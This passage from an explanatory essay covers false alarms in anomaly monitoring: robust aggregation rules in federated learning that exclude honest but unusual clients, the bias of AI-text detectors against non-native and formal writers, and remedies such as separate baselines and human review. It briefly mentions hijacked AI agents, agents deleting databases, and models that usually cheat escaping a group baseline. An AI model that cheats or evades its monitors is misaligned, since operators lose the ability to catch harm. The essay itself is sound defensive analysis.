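Suppose seven clients each send one number and the server expects at most one malicious client. Krum then scores each number by adding up its squared distances to the four nearest others. Five honest clients with similar data send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. A sixth honest client, perhaps a hospital that treats a rare disease, sends 4.0, and an attacker sends 50. The server applies 1.2 because it has the lowest score, 0.10, although the six honest updates average 1.67. The hospital's score is about 30, and the attacker's is over 9,000. Krum excludes the attacker, but it also ignores the hospital whenever the hospital's data make its update unusual.

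Blanchard and colleagues assumed that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. In that case, ignoring most of them does little harm, because any honest update is a fair sample. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with 20 clients and no attackers. In the uneven version, some digits were much rarer than others and the clients held different data:

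| How the server combines updates | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With Krum and the two medians, the model learned only the two or three most common digits. *Centered clipping* avoided this because it shrinks distant updates instead of discarding them. Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed *bucketing*, in which the server averages small random groups of updates before it applies a rule such as Krum. The averages resemble each other more than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to keep ignoring the same clients. However, one malicious client contaminates its whole bucket, so if 10% of clients are malicious and each bucket holds two updates, up to 20% of the buckets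 are contaminated.

In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) note that very uneven data can resemble an attack. Their method still gives more weight to updates that are close to others, but it reduces the weight of updates that are suspiciously alike, since cooperating attackers may send near-copies.

Update size is another poor guide to a client's intent. *q-fair* federated learning gives more influence to clients for whom the shared model performs poorly. It multiplies each client's update by a power of that client's *loss*, the model's error on the client's data. These clients therefore tend to send large updates, and a filter that rejects large updates tends to exclude them.

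Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, use a small trusted set instead, with 20 labeled examples of each class. The server calculates what update each class would produce, and then checks whether a client's update could be a mixture of these. It first rejects updates that are implausibly large compared with the median, and then those that fit no mixture well. The researchers compared FUSE with a size filter under seven attacks. In this table, "high-loss" means the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss:

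| Data | High-loss updates rejected, size filter | High-loss updates rejected, FUSE | Same, worst attack for FUSE | Malicious updates rejected, FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35% | 0.2% | 1% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 96% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 24% | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| News articles | 22% | 9.7% | 68% | 86% |

FUSE is much better than the size filter, which caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious updates. However, FUSE was designed to reject exactly four updates per round, because each round had ten honest updates and four malicious ones. In one attack on the news data, it caught none of the malicious updates, so all four rejections fell on honest clients. It rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates, which is worse than the 40% expected from rejecting four honest updates at random.

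The same thing happens if the server expects four attackers and there are none. In a test on the handwritten digits, the share of the fairness-weighted influence that honest clients kept fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. Average accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that would have missed the drop.

### Writing that is too predictable

Many detectors of AI-written text rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. AI-written text tends to be predictable, so these detectors flag writing that is too typical rather than too strange.

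Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

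The researchers then had ChatGPT change the vocabulary. Making the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's lowered the false-positive rate from 61% to 12%, and simplifying the American essays raised it from 5% to 57%, so word choice was enough to produce most of the difference. People with a limited vocabulary more often use the expected word, and the detectors flagged this as a sign of machine writing. The TOEFL essays were probably ordinary for TOEFL candidates, but they looked abnormal because the norm was based on fluent writers.

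Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old language model. Later studies support their explanation but show that the size of the bias depends on the language, the kind of text and the detector.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three types of detector. With the same newer language model, the researchers confirmed that the TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones, but in Czech the non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones. Learners' limited vocabulary makes their text more predictable, while their grammatical mistakes make it less so. The researchers think the mistakes matter more in Czech because its word forms are more complex. But one of their detectors, trained mostly on news,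 magazines and books, flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT.

Detectors also flag formal human writing in English. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) reports that one trained detector, at its default threshold, flagged 70% of formal student essays by native speakers and 34% of *New York Times* articles. Correcting the grammar of non-native essays made them look more like AI writing, which fits the explanation given for Czech. Smirnov argues that training mainly amplifies a measure of typicality that the underlying language model already had. This measure helps detectors recognize text from unfamiliar AI models but also makes them flag formal human writing. None of 56 detectors did well at both recognizing such text and avoiding these false flags.

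Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a native speaker edited them. These are the false-positive rates of five of the detectors on manuscripts from before ChatGPT:

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93% | 94% |
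| Fast-DetectGPT | 25% | 32% |
| MAGE | 17% | 8% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The study didn't include manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers are flagged more often. The data came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. But the authorship and content of each manuscript stayed the same, so the changes in flag rates must come from style.

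The kind of text also matters. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's 2019 detector, also based on RoBERTa, on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged only 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. This small difference remained when the researchers controlled for length and predictability. They couldn't verify who was autistic, and some of the posts may have been AI-written.

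Some commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds very low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT, when only essays labeled entirely AI-written count as flagged. Also counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. The rate per applicant is higher than the rate per essay because applicants submit several essays. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and an applicant submits eight, the chance of at least one false flag is about 4% if the errors are independent.

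A detector with a low average error rate can still make more errors on some groups than on others. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which essays by learners of English were labeled machine-written more often across 16 systems. So the 61% figure is out of date as a general error rate, but the bias against learners of English has not disappeared. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* adds that some of this bias may come from the conditions in which learners usually write, such as a test with a strict format, rather than from the learners themselves.

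### What false alarms cost

When most alerts are false, people may stop taking them seriously, as Axelsson expected. Reviewing one group too often also leaves less time to review everyone else. In the bank example with 10% night workers, the monitor misses nearly all the fraud among day workers.

False alarms can also suppress useful new behavior. An agent that finds a better way to do a task, or starts using a new tool, departs from its baseline just as a hijacked agent does. If the operator blocks every departure, the agent can only repeat what it has done before. People may also change their behavior to avoid alerts. Liang and colleagues point out that non-native writers might have to use AI to vary their vocabulary so that detectors don't flag their writing as AI-generated.

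In training, flagging unusual examples can mean losing rare but informative data, such as the less common digits in the handwriting experiment. Unlike common examples, which are often redundant, a rare example may be the only source of what it can teach.

Operators still have reason to look at unusual behavior, since it may be the only sign of a new kind of harm. Whether an alert is worthwhile depends on what the operator does with it. Suppose one alert in ten is correct and a review costs $10. Finding one harmful session then costs $100, which is cheap if the session would have deleted a customer database. If the operator instead blocks every flagged session, and blocking a harmless one costs $200 in lost work, then stopping one harmful session means blocking nine harmless ones, which costs $1,800. The same monitor can be accurate enough to trigger reviews but not to block sessions automatically.

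### Comparing the remedies

*Separate baselines* for each group or task prevent many false alarms. If the bank compared night workers with other night workers, it would flag 5% of each group. An operator of AI agents can keep separate baselines for coding and booking flights without legal difficulty. But each baseline then has fewer examples. With 100 examples, only one lies beyond a 1% threshold, which is too few to set the threshold reliably. A separate baseline can also hide harm that is common within the group, such as cheating by models that usually cheat.

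Adjusting the threshold for a particular kind of text helps in a similar way. When Smirnov set a detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on ordinary human answers, the detector flagged 40% of formal student essays. With a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the AI-written text in a familiar domain, it flagged only 5.5% of those essays. But a threshold that caught 90% of the text from unfamiliar AI models also flagged 69% of formal human writing from other sources.

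Reviewing flagged cases instead of blocking them limits the damage from a false alarm, and people can be very good at it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 study in which five people who used language models daily made only one error on 300 articles. It also cites evidence that an "AI" label influences people's judgment of a passage more than the text does. Reviewers should therefore judge a case before they learn its score, ideally with some unflagged cases mixed in. Review comes too late if the harmful action is quick and irreversible, so an operator may have to hold a few dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, until someone approves them. Centered clipping is a similar compromise in federated learning, since it limits an unusual client's influence without excluding the client.

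A second test for harm can make alerts much more reliable. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example raised 1,089 alerts per 100,000 sessions, of which 90 were correct. Suppose a second test confirms 90% of the flagged sessions that are harmful and wrongly confirms 5% of those that are harmless. That leaves 81 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so the share of correct alerts rises from 8% to 62%. The second test would miss nine harmful sessions, in addition to the ten that the first monitor missed.

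Checking a flag with a second test works only if the second test doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. All seven detectors that Liang tested wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all seven to agree on at most three.

A good second test is to look for direct evidence of harm. Chambers and Kelley note that a plagiarism checker can provide evidence, while a detector of AI-written text gives only a verdict and a probability that nobody can check. That is a strong reason not to punish a student based on a detector alone, and Liang and colleagues warned against using such detectors to evaluate people's work. An agent's log is often more informative because it may show who received an email or which files the agent deleted.
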